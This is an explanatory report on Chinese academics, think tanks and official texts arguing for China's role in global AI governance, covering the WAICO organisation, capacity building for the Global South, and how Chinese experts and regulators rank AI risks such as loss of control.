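# Chinese scholars' and think tanks' arguments for China's role in global AI governance

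## Who are the Chinese experts, and how close are they to the government?

Global AI governance is the loose collection of rules, standards and institutions through which countries try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is new and little of it is binding. China's government has wanted a role in it for almost a decade. Its 2017 AI development plan promised active participation, as DigiChina noted in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

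A fairly small circle of Chinese academics and research institutes has built the case for China's role in global AI governance. They argue that developing countries should have a real say in the rules, that countries should control AI's dangers together, and that China's own regulation offers useful experience. Almost all of them work for institutions that the Chinese state owns or supervises, and some hold advisory posts in government. Readers who want to know what Chinese experts think, or what Beijing is likely to do, need to know these affiliations, though they don't by themselves make an argument unsound.

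### What the government has put forward

Four official texts set out the policy that the experts interpret. The first is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Britain was about to host the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the initiative, the government holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but American limits on chip exports are the obvious target. The government also wants risk-based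 testing, human control over AI, more voice for developing countries, and UN discussions about a new international institution.

In July 2024 China took the developing-country part of this programme to the UN General Assembly. It introduced a resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on the training, equipment, computing power and know-how that countries need to use and govern AI themselves. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and Xinhua, in *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), counted more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution was easy to support because it leaves out military AI and its operative verbs are mostly ones like "encourages" and "calls upon", so a government could sponsor it without promising any money.

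The Chinese government released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* a year later, in 2025. The plan has thirteen points and is more practical. It treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. It also proposes joint laboratories, cross-border open-source communities, and platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

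On 17 June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on world order in general. In the full text carried by CGTN, the passage on AI is short and mostly lists earlier initiatives, but it adds a demand that weapon systems stay under human control at all times. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the 45-page paper as balancing global ambition with financial restraint. The white paper also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026.

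### The people and where they work

None of the four texts explains how anyone would test a dangerous model across borders, or what China would accept from other countries in return. Scholars work on these questions, and Xue Lan is probably the best connected of them. He teaches public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and of Schwarzman College, whose master's students mostly come from abroad. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), and is a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to KeAi's profile *Lan Xue*.

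In Xue's case, the path from adviser to policy is easy to follow. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe this in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Abroad, Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. In May 2026 he joined a discussion on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders.

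Tsinghua approved the Institute for AI International Governance in April 2020. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs its academic committee. The institute's staff write policy research, recommend rules for China and organise conferences with foreign experts, but they do not test AI models. Tsinghua is a public university, and Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. They also describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the leadership.

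The party's influence is easier to see at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was its founding chair, and Da Wei is now its director. According to the CISS staff list, a deputy secretary of the university's party committee heads the management committee. The centre says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". Xiao Qian, a deputy director who writes often on AI, is also vice dean of I-AIIG, and Fu has served as I-AIIG's honorary chair. Elmgren and Guest, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), noted a large overlap in staff between the two institutes. It is therefore safer to count a position they share as one opinion than as two.

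CISS is best known abroad for its track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. The two have held 14 rounds since October 2019. Brookings disclosed in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) that two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks. Participants in the February 2026 round in Munich spent part of it discussing what "loss of control" means. Three months later, CISS held a seminar on risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and attendees included experts from the Chinese military's National Defense University. Foreign experts' ideas can therefore reach people close to the security apparatus, but it is much harder to see from outside which ones decision-makers adopt.

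The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the closest of these bodies to the state, because it is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It began third-party AI testing in 2018, according to Elmgren and Guest. Companies have a commercial reason to submit their models, since a good score helps sell them. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A former vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving ministry official attended its February 2026 meeting alongside CAICT's president, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT can influence company practice more directly than a professor can by publishing an article. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments that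 the alliance released.

Fudan University in Shanghai, also public, houses the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Zhang also belonged to the group that wrote one of the two scholarly drafts for a Chinese AI law, which has no official status.

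Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the only one of these organisations outside both the universities and the ministries. It convenes discussions on AI safety, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also works with the state, and in March 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. Because it depends on this kind of access, it has reason to be tactful even if no official gives it instructions.

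### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Several of these experts and institutions came together in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents.

Events abroad prompted the push for a Chinese AI safety institute. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. China signed the summit's declaration but had no such body. In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's yearly conference, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of creating one. The following month the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social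 policy for five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes, apparently competing for the national role. China was not among the ten members of an international network of safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina attributed its absence at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute that could join.

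China eventually settled on a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so the government did not have to choose a single institution. Fu Ying described the coalition in a Hong Kong newspaper as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, "established with government support", but it remains unclear which department gave that support.

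Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. Its website existed only in English. The association gave foreign institutes a counterpart to talk to without subjecting Chinese developers to a new inspector, which suited a leadership whose immediate priority was economic growth. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a separate budget, whereas the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CAICT and other members tested models, but the association itself did not.

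CnAISDA apparently has not changed much on paper. In July 2026 it organised a closed workshop at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still describes it as a "collaborative network" that represents China, and doesn't mention staff, money or testing powers. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because a press notice might leave out such details.

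Outside observers at the same conference saw more progress among the members, whose ability to test frontier models has grown. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because China is spreading the work over a network of specialised bodies. He rates the Shanghai laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable of them, but found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before release.

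In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's Paris launch, the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership's views. The timing is consistent with that, but the Politburo has many other advisers who could have prompted much the same wording.

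### One word for safety and security

The Chinese name of CnAISDA includes anquan (安全), a word whose double meaning causes confusion throughout this subject. It covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents or from the system itself, and security against adversaries or threats to the state. Chinese speakers use it in "national security" and "cybersecurity" as well as in "AI safety". The word is also politically loaded. DigiChina counts the balance between anquan and development among Xi's core messages. The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

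Singer and colleagues reprint the Chinese and English versions of a document that CnAISDA shared in Paris. In the passage on technical safeguards, the Chinese text uses anquan, which can mean either safety or security, throughout. The English has "AI safety" in one sentence and "AI security research networks" in the next, and a reader could easily take these for two different projects. Official English texts vary too. The 2023 Initiative says the government wants AI to be "more secure, reliable, controllable", while the 2025 Action Plan has "safety, reliability, controllability". A change of translator would explain this difference just as well as a change of policy. Elmgren and Guest often write "safety/security" and leave the choice open.

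Triolo observes that in China anquan has more often meant public safety and social stability than catastrophic accidents or loss of control, although he saw signs of change in 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, reports that contacts close to the regulators defined it in practice as security and control of information. A Chinese official who calls for AI anquan may therefore be thinking of a system escaping human control, a data leak, or a chatbot that gives politically unwelcome answers. The examples the official gives are usually a better guide to the intended meaning than the word itself.

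### How much weight each kind of source can bear

At the end of July 2026 the People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, published an interview with Xue Lan about AI's risks and China's responsibility for governing them, which Pekingnology later discussed. Party editors review everything in that newspaper, so the interview is good evidence of which expert ideas the leadership is content to circulate, but weak evidence of where an expert privately disagrees. At about the same time, a Tsinghua institute posted on its WeChat account a lecture in which Xue said that outside a few sectors AI had brought "much anticipation but little tangible progress", a blunt judgement in a country that is pushing AI adoption hard. Xue revised the English translation himself, so it is reliable as a statement of his views, though he could also have adjusted it for foreign readers.

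CAICT's reports are most useful as a sign of what regulators are considering. They are unlikely to contain criticism of those regulators, since the ministry is CAICT's parent body. University scholars have more freedom, especially to raise technical doubts and warn about risk, and foreign co-authors or reviewers may challenge weak claims in their papers, but they still work under the party's supervision.

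English-language newsletters have a different bias because their editors select what to include. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, collects Chinese comment on the talks that Xi and President Trump agreed to in May 2026. The editors warn that these views are not official policy but say they help to shape the domestic debate. They also choose material for readers who care about AI safety, so someone who read nothing else would probably overestimate how much Chinese developers worry about loss of control. Graylin found that worry largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

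Comparing what the same person says at home and abroad helps show whether warnings of catastrophe are meant only for foreigners. Yao also gave such a warning to a Chinese audience, at WAIC in 2024, when the conference was still almost exclusively domestic, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* He said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A prominent Chinese scientist can evidently talk about human extinction in public. Silence is harder to interpret. A scholar who never objects to political censorship of chatbots may approve of it, or may keep quiet to avoid the consequences of objecting.

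## Why do they say China should lead, and what would the Global South gain?

Xue Lan's People's Daily interview of July 2026 contains perhaps the most compact case for Chinese leadership in AI governance. Xue makes it in pieces, while answering a journalist's questions. In the translation that Pekingnology published, the pieces fit together roughly like this:

1. Building the largest AI models takes so much talent and computing power that perhaps only China and the United States can do it at the frontier.
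2. A country with that much capability has a matching responsibility to the rest of the world.
3. There is little reason at present to expect more from the United States.
4. China's leadership therefore matters all the more.

The first and third steps are factual claims, which evidence can support or weaken. The second is a moral claim, and the conclusion depends on both kinds of claim.

The first step of the argument holds up, although China is far behind the United States in private investment. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University study, notes that the production of AI models remains concentrated in the two countries. It also cites Stanford University's figures for private AI investment in 2025, which were $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. These figures leave out state funding, and Chinese developers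 have done a good deal with less money. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), another Fudan study, reports that by February 2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than a billion times. Downloads measure popularity more than capability, but they do make China an important supplier to countries that can't build their own models.

The moral step in the argument is weaker. The interviewer proposed the general principle that more advanced technology places more responsibility on its users, and Xue applied it to China, saying that the country was accepting responsibilities "commensurate with its technological development". This is plausible as a claim about duties, since a country that can reduce a danger or relieve a need without much sacrifice probably should. But such a duty wouldn't give China a right to lead, because China could meet it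 by paying for programmes that other countries run. Xue also compares China with the leading countries in the first two industrial revolutions, which had to find the way forward for everyone else. The precedent is awkward, since several of those countries used their lead to colonise much of what people now call the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

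Xue declines to elaborate on these low expectations of Washington. Yao Xu and colleagues supply some support for them, noting that President Trump's administration rescinded its predecessor's main order on AI and turned policy towards competitiveness and infrastructure. But that describes only one administration. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution that tied AI to sustainable development, the kind of initiative Xue finds scarce among national governments. Washington and Beijing were also reportedly preparing for talks on AI safety when the interview appeared, so Xue's low expectations make most sense as a remark about help for third countries.

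Even if all three steps are right, the UN or a group of middle-sized countries might fill the gap instead of China. Xue answers that China has the companies, the talent and above all the political will, which "comes first". To show that will, Xue mostly cites China's sense of responsibility as a major country. Such a statement in the party's own newspaper is weak evidence, and China's actual commitments are a better test.

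### What the writers mean by "inclusive"

Chinese scholars usually pair the call for leadership with a promise that the resulting system will be inclusive. Xue explained the idea in a conversation with Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University, also in the People's Daily. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it as *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The conversation dates from between March and the end of June 2026, since the same edition of the newsletter covers a law that China's legislature passed in March and that was due to take effect on 1 July.

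In this conversation, the three scholars treat inclusiveness mainly as a matter of relations between states. Xue argues that countries of all sizes and abilities should take part equally in writing the rules, and that a few technological powers should not decide for everyone. Tang wants developing countries to get a fair share of seats. All three want the UN at the centre of AI governance.

They also agree that a seat is of little use to a government that lacks the means to use it, which is why so much of the discussion is about capacity building. Xue traces the Global South's weakness to poor education and research, a lack of skilled people and outdated infrastructure. Song would start with a stable electricity supply and network connections. Tang suggests that the major powers jointly build systems for disease warning, crop health and carbon monitoring, and open them to developing countries.

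The last element is opposition to technology blocs. Song wants to stop major powers from forming camps around AI and blockading everyone else. Xiao Qian makes the same complaint more mildly in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an essay for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xiao accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns, but warns that export controls on advanced chips and rules that keep data inside a country's borders are creating new divides. China has such data rules itself, so the argument applies to Beijing as well as Washington. Ending chip controls would benefit Chinese developers almost at once, whereas a country without reliable electricity would still be unable to run a large data centre.

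Xiao also writes that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health care, schools and farming are often "more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". This seems to describe accurately what a health ministry in a poor country worries about. But giving frontier governance less attention is risky, because an accident with a frontier model could harm countries that had no part in building it.

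The scholars are fairly open about how far off this is. Xue says the leading AI countries compete rather than cooperate, which has weakened the trust that any agreement needs. Existing institutions overlap and sometimes conflict, leaving governments in what Xue calls a "maze of rules". Song expects private companies to resist, and observes that some countries with less developed AI are not very enthusiastic about building a global system. Song attributes this to their not having felt AI's impact yet and not understanding its risks and opportunities. Another possibility is that a government with only a handful of technology officials understands the issue well enough but has more urgent work for them.

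This lack of enthusiasm matters because Xi Jinping has presented China's new AI organisation as a response to demand from the Global South. Some at Tsinghua also have doubts about the South's role. In April 2026, Xiao hosted a CISS podcast, *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance*, on whether these countries shape the rules or are "merely limited participants within a predetermined agenda".

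### WAICO as a test

WAICO, the new cooperation organisation, is China's clearest attempt to turn these ideas into an institution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it will be an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation and global governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) records founders from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Ethiopia.

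Membership then grew quickly. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News's *More Countries Sign the Agreement Establishing WAICO* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *Decision on Approving the Agreement to Establish WAICO* (2026). Yicai's *China First to Approve the WAICO Agreement* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members and said China had been the first to ratify. He named no other country that had ratified, and still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running. Nearly four months after the signing, WAICO had members and a host city but apparently no programmes of its own.

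China's own promises, which Xi announced at the Shanghai conference, are more concrete. According to an AI-generated summary in Caixin Global (2026), China will, over five years, offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, set up application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and deploy its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. Mazu could save lives if it works well. The training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but small compared with the gap the scholars describe.

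Leaders from developing countries welcomed the organisation, and some had requests. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office, according to Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, was more concerned with online scams and human trafficking. An Ethiopian representative told the People's Daily that Chinese AI was particularly useful because it could handle Amharic, which other developers may have neglected.

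Guests at a Chinese summit are unlikely to criticise the host, so their requests are more informative than their praise. Hun Manet asked for computing power, which none of China's three pledges covers, but open Chinese models partly meet the request for better access.

Open models are also central to the case for WAICO made by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. In a short newspaper article, *Why Did China Propose WAICO?*, Lu (2026) argues that China can serve as an example because it belongs to the Global South and reached the front rank by its own efforts. Lu contrasts China's open, lightweight models with a Western approach of closed systems, control and monopoly. Small, downloadable models suit places where computing power is scarce, but the contrast is overstated, because the American company Meta has also released open models. Countries also don't need a treaty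 organisation to download a model, so Lu's argument supports openness better than it supports WAICO, unless the organisation pays for the training and hardware poorer countries need to use the models.

WAICO is outside the UN system, even though China's government and its scholars want the UN at the centre of AI governance. Xue calls the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception". Xue says that the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, but that many issues still need someone to take concrete action, which WAICO can do.

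This reply is convincing for a body that trains officials and runs projects, but less so if WAICO begins to write standards, since it would then add to the maze that Xue complained about a few months earlier. The founding agreement leaves room for that because it lists global governance among WAICO's aims. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His goodwill makes open rivalry between the UN and WAICO less likely, but it doesn't settle how they will divide the work.

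### One Global South or several?

Much of the case rests on the assumption that developing countries want broadly the same things, which Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang think is a mistake. In July 2026, for the conference that launched WAICO, they sorted about 22 countries and regions by what each can do and what it wants.

They assessed capability by looking at infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, using at least two or three kinds of hard data for each case. They then judged each government's priorities from national strategies, budgets and cooperation agreements, cross-checked the two assessments, and identified four types.

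| Type | Examples | Usual approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, most other African Union members | Use AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Strategies without the money, computing power or staff to carry them out |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, ASEAN as a group | Adapt outside rules through flexible regional guidelines | Guidelines that bind nobody very tightly |
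| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Build national computing power and promote their own rules | National ambitions that may conflict with speaking for the South |
| External-embedding | Pacific island states, Caribbean countries, Uruguay | Borrow rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Dependence on outsiders for technology, money and rules at once |

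Countries in the Global South differ widely. Cai and Guan's table lists 296 data centres in India and three in Rwanda. Some countries rely mostly on American cloud services, others on Chinese infrastructure and open models. Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a unified "third pole" soon. They expect looser coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages.

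The boundaries between the types are less clear than the table suggests. Egypt and Uruguay are similar on several of the study's indicators. They rank 52nd and 55th for government readiness and have 13 and 10 data centres, yet Egypt is in the sovereignty-shaping group and Uruguay is in the weakest one. The grouping must therefore depend heavily on judgements about what each government wants. Cai and Guan acknowledge that their capability tiers rest in considerable part on estimation, that their data come from different years, and that more than 100 economies are missing. These weaknesses don't justify treating the Global South as a single bloc, because the gap between India and Fiji would remain under any reasonable method.

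Their recommendations are more ambitious than most official texts. They include a summit on AI capability and development to run alongside the AI safety summits, and a joint fund that would give every region a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end chips. Each of the least developed countries would get three to five certified regulatory specialists within three years. Neighbouring countries would accept one another's test results in areas such as health and education. The weakest states would start with basic data protection and procurement rules before trying anything as elaborate as the EU's AI Act.

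Cai and Guan, then, consider a government included once it can evaluate a model, check a contract and get computing power. By that standard, WAICO's 38 signatures are only a beginning. The study also makes the organisation's task look harder, because one budget has to serve countries with different needs. Brazil may want help to compete with the large powers, while Togo may need people who can read a cloud contract.

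### Objections about rights, dependence and influence

Yaqiu Wang objected in a March 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, that equality among states does not address the rights of the people who live in them. WAICO is an example, since its members include Iran and Sudan as well as Brazil. Its founding agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. But Xinhua's summary mentions no protection against censorship or surveillance, and the three scholars discuss "people-centred" AI in terms of welfare and human dignity in general.

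Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan in effect reply that China should not make any political system, regulatory model or set of values a condition of its help, because each country has the right to choose its own path. Many developing countries have reason to dislike the conditions that richer countries attach to aid, so this argument has some force. But respect for sovereignty protects governments. It doesn't help a citizen whose government buys an AI system to monitor dissidents, and Yao and colleagues don't propose a safeguard for that case.

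Another worry is dependence, and much of this criticism comes from the Chinese scholars themselves. Tang warns AI powers against exporting cloud services and pre-trained models that carry particular values and create "new forms of dependency". Cai and Guan compare some technical help to conditional lending, in that it looks like capacity building but can tie the recipient to the supplier. Xue openly acknowledges that Chinese companies may find valuable growth by building infrastructure abroad, and that what they learn may improve AI at home. He calls this a flow of benefits in both directions.

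The main test of these arrangements is whether the buyer can leave, not whether both sides gain, since most trade benefits both sides. Yao Xu and colleagues present Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a fully "sovereign" AI system, and part of that system runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. If relations worsened, Malaysia could keep and adapt the models, but it would find the chips much harder to replace.

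Cai and Guan's remedy is to write "non-lock-in" clauses into contracts, which would let a government move its data, inspect the model, train local engineers and change supplier. They explicitly apply these clauses to Chinese projects as well as American and European ones. Yao Xu and colleagues add that China shouldn't require partners to cut ties with other countries' technology. These proposals are sensible and would be easy to check. If Chinese contracts under the new pledges include such clauses, the charge of dependence will be much weaker.

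Other critics, including the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, see a bid for influence. The Chinese outlet Caixin Global says in its summary that WAICO underscores Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. The Tracking People's Daily newsletter suggests that Beijing may prefer a UN framework partly because it fears the United States will pull ahead.

Xue has argued explicitly for Chinese leadership and would hardly deny the ambition. Ethiopia or Cambodia could still benefit from an influential China, and governments that deal with several powers at once can often get better terms from each. It is harder to tell whether the other members could outvote China inside WAICO. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement. Xinhua's reports on the agreement don't mention voting rules, budget shares or how members will choose the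 head of the secretariat. Whether members have the equality Xue describes in practice will depend more on those provisions than on the number of signatures.

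## What do they mean by AI safety, and does Chinese practice bear them out?

The experts' other main argument is that an accident with a powerful AI system could harm people far from the country that built it, so the countries with the most capable developers, including China, need to agree on precautions. How strongly this argument supports a role for China depends on which dangers the experts have in mind, and they rank those dangers quite differently.

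### How the experts rank the dangers

In his People's Daily interview, as translated by Pekingnology, Xue Lan sorts AI's risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. He calls loss of control the most concerning. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, while the systemic effects are only starting, because society has not yet adopted AI on a really large scale.

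Xue is most definite about AI that improves itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers. Nobody could then know how capable the system might become, and he says this stage "must be avoided". But when the interviewer asks whether a pause in development could work, Xue describes the danger again and does not answer the question.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked loss of control much lower in a November 2025 safety report. According to the summary in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they do fairly little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. CAICT accepts that loss of control would do very severe harm, but gives it "medium-low" priority because it considers it unlikely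 in the near term and the technology immature.

CAICT's method partly counts the same point twice, because immature technology is one reason a risk is unlikely soon. An unlikely risk can also deserve more attention than a likely one if its harm would be severe enough. The ranking is easier to defend as a guide to what inspectors should do this year. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so some of its disagreement with Xue is about timing. The newsletter's editors were more surprised that CAICT left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed them.

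A third group of experts was more worried than CAICT and more specific than Xue. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It was written for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. They warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed a UN-centred system in which countries would share testing tools, warn one another early and restrict AI's use in sensitive weapons-related work. If someone identified a catastrophic risk, agreed emergency procedures would allow for suspending risky experiments and halting the model's deployment.

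An emergency halt would be difficult to apply to China's most popular AI products, which are open models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that users have already downloaded. In a 2025 presentation, CAICT staff also warned that open-source communities make misuse easier, and gave the example of a criminal tool that anyone could set up in under five minutes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, discussed the presentation in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

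The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI. *AI Safety in China* concluded that experts, more than political leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks there.

### Did the regulators move towards the more worried view?

By September 2026 the regulators were describing the danger in terms much closer to Xue's. On 10 September AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI. By the end of the month TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, had published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes its warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which is similar to the runaway cycle Xue described in July. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version could preview technical standards and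 possibly regulations, so the new wording may have practical effects later.

The party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further in mid-November with an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

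Officials still mean several things by safety, as the double meaning of anquan would suggest. In an essay that same September, the minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Qiushi article alone does not show how much of the official concern is about keeping the party in power.

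Some institutional changes match the new language. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and in February 2026 CAICT widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Emergency planning has changed less. A Chinese standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies in 2025, but AI Safety in China noted at the time that they mention frontier risks only briefly. The guidelines are far less ambitious than what the World Internet Conference experts had in mind.

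### Safety as a shared interest of the two leading powers

Much of the case for international cooperation rests on the idea that safety is what economists call a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If developers avoid a catastrophe, people in countries that did nothing to prevent it are safer too. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the effort and expense to others, which is a reason for the two countries with the most advanced developers to go first.

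Experts at CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, have developed this argument for China and the United States in particular. Their talks with Brookings have produced three reports on AI terminology alone, which is slow work but useful given the ambiguity of anquan. In June 2026 the centre published five essays based partly on those talks, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

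Xiao Qian's essay gives the most persuasive reason for the two governments to talk. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, so an unintended cyber incident could start a crisis. This argument holds even if the governments distrust each other completely, since neither gains from retaliating against an accident. Xiao proposes discussions of safety testing, channels for reporting major incidents, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Elsewhere she has called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow agreements.

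Xiao's essay is less even-handed about who has to change. She asks Washington for a "shift in mindset" but asks nothing comparable of Beijing, which she presents as already open to dialogue.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, starts from Xi Jinping and President Biden's November 2024 agreement that nuclear weapons should stay under human control. He would invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he would also examine those systems step by step to find where AI adds risk. Sun uses the phrase "global public good" mainly for joint projects such as climate monitoring and disease forecasting. These would be easier to agree on than nuclear measures, but they would do little about loss of control.

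Other Chinese experts support cooperation for somewhat different reasons. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to create an effective system. In his CISS essay, Sun rejects the idea of a "G2" that runs things for everyone else, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan insists that the Global South must take part. Cai also warns that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her point is fair, but it also suits Chinese companies. AI Safety in China's May 2026 survey includes the views of Fu, Cai and the think tank's researchers.

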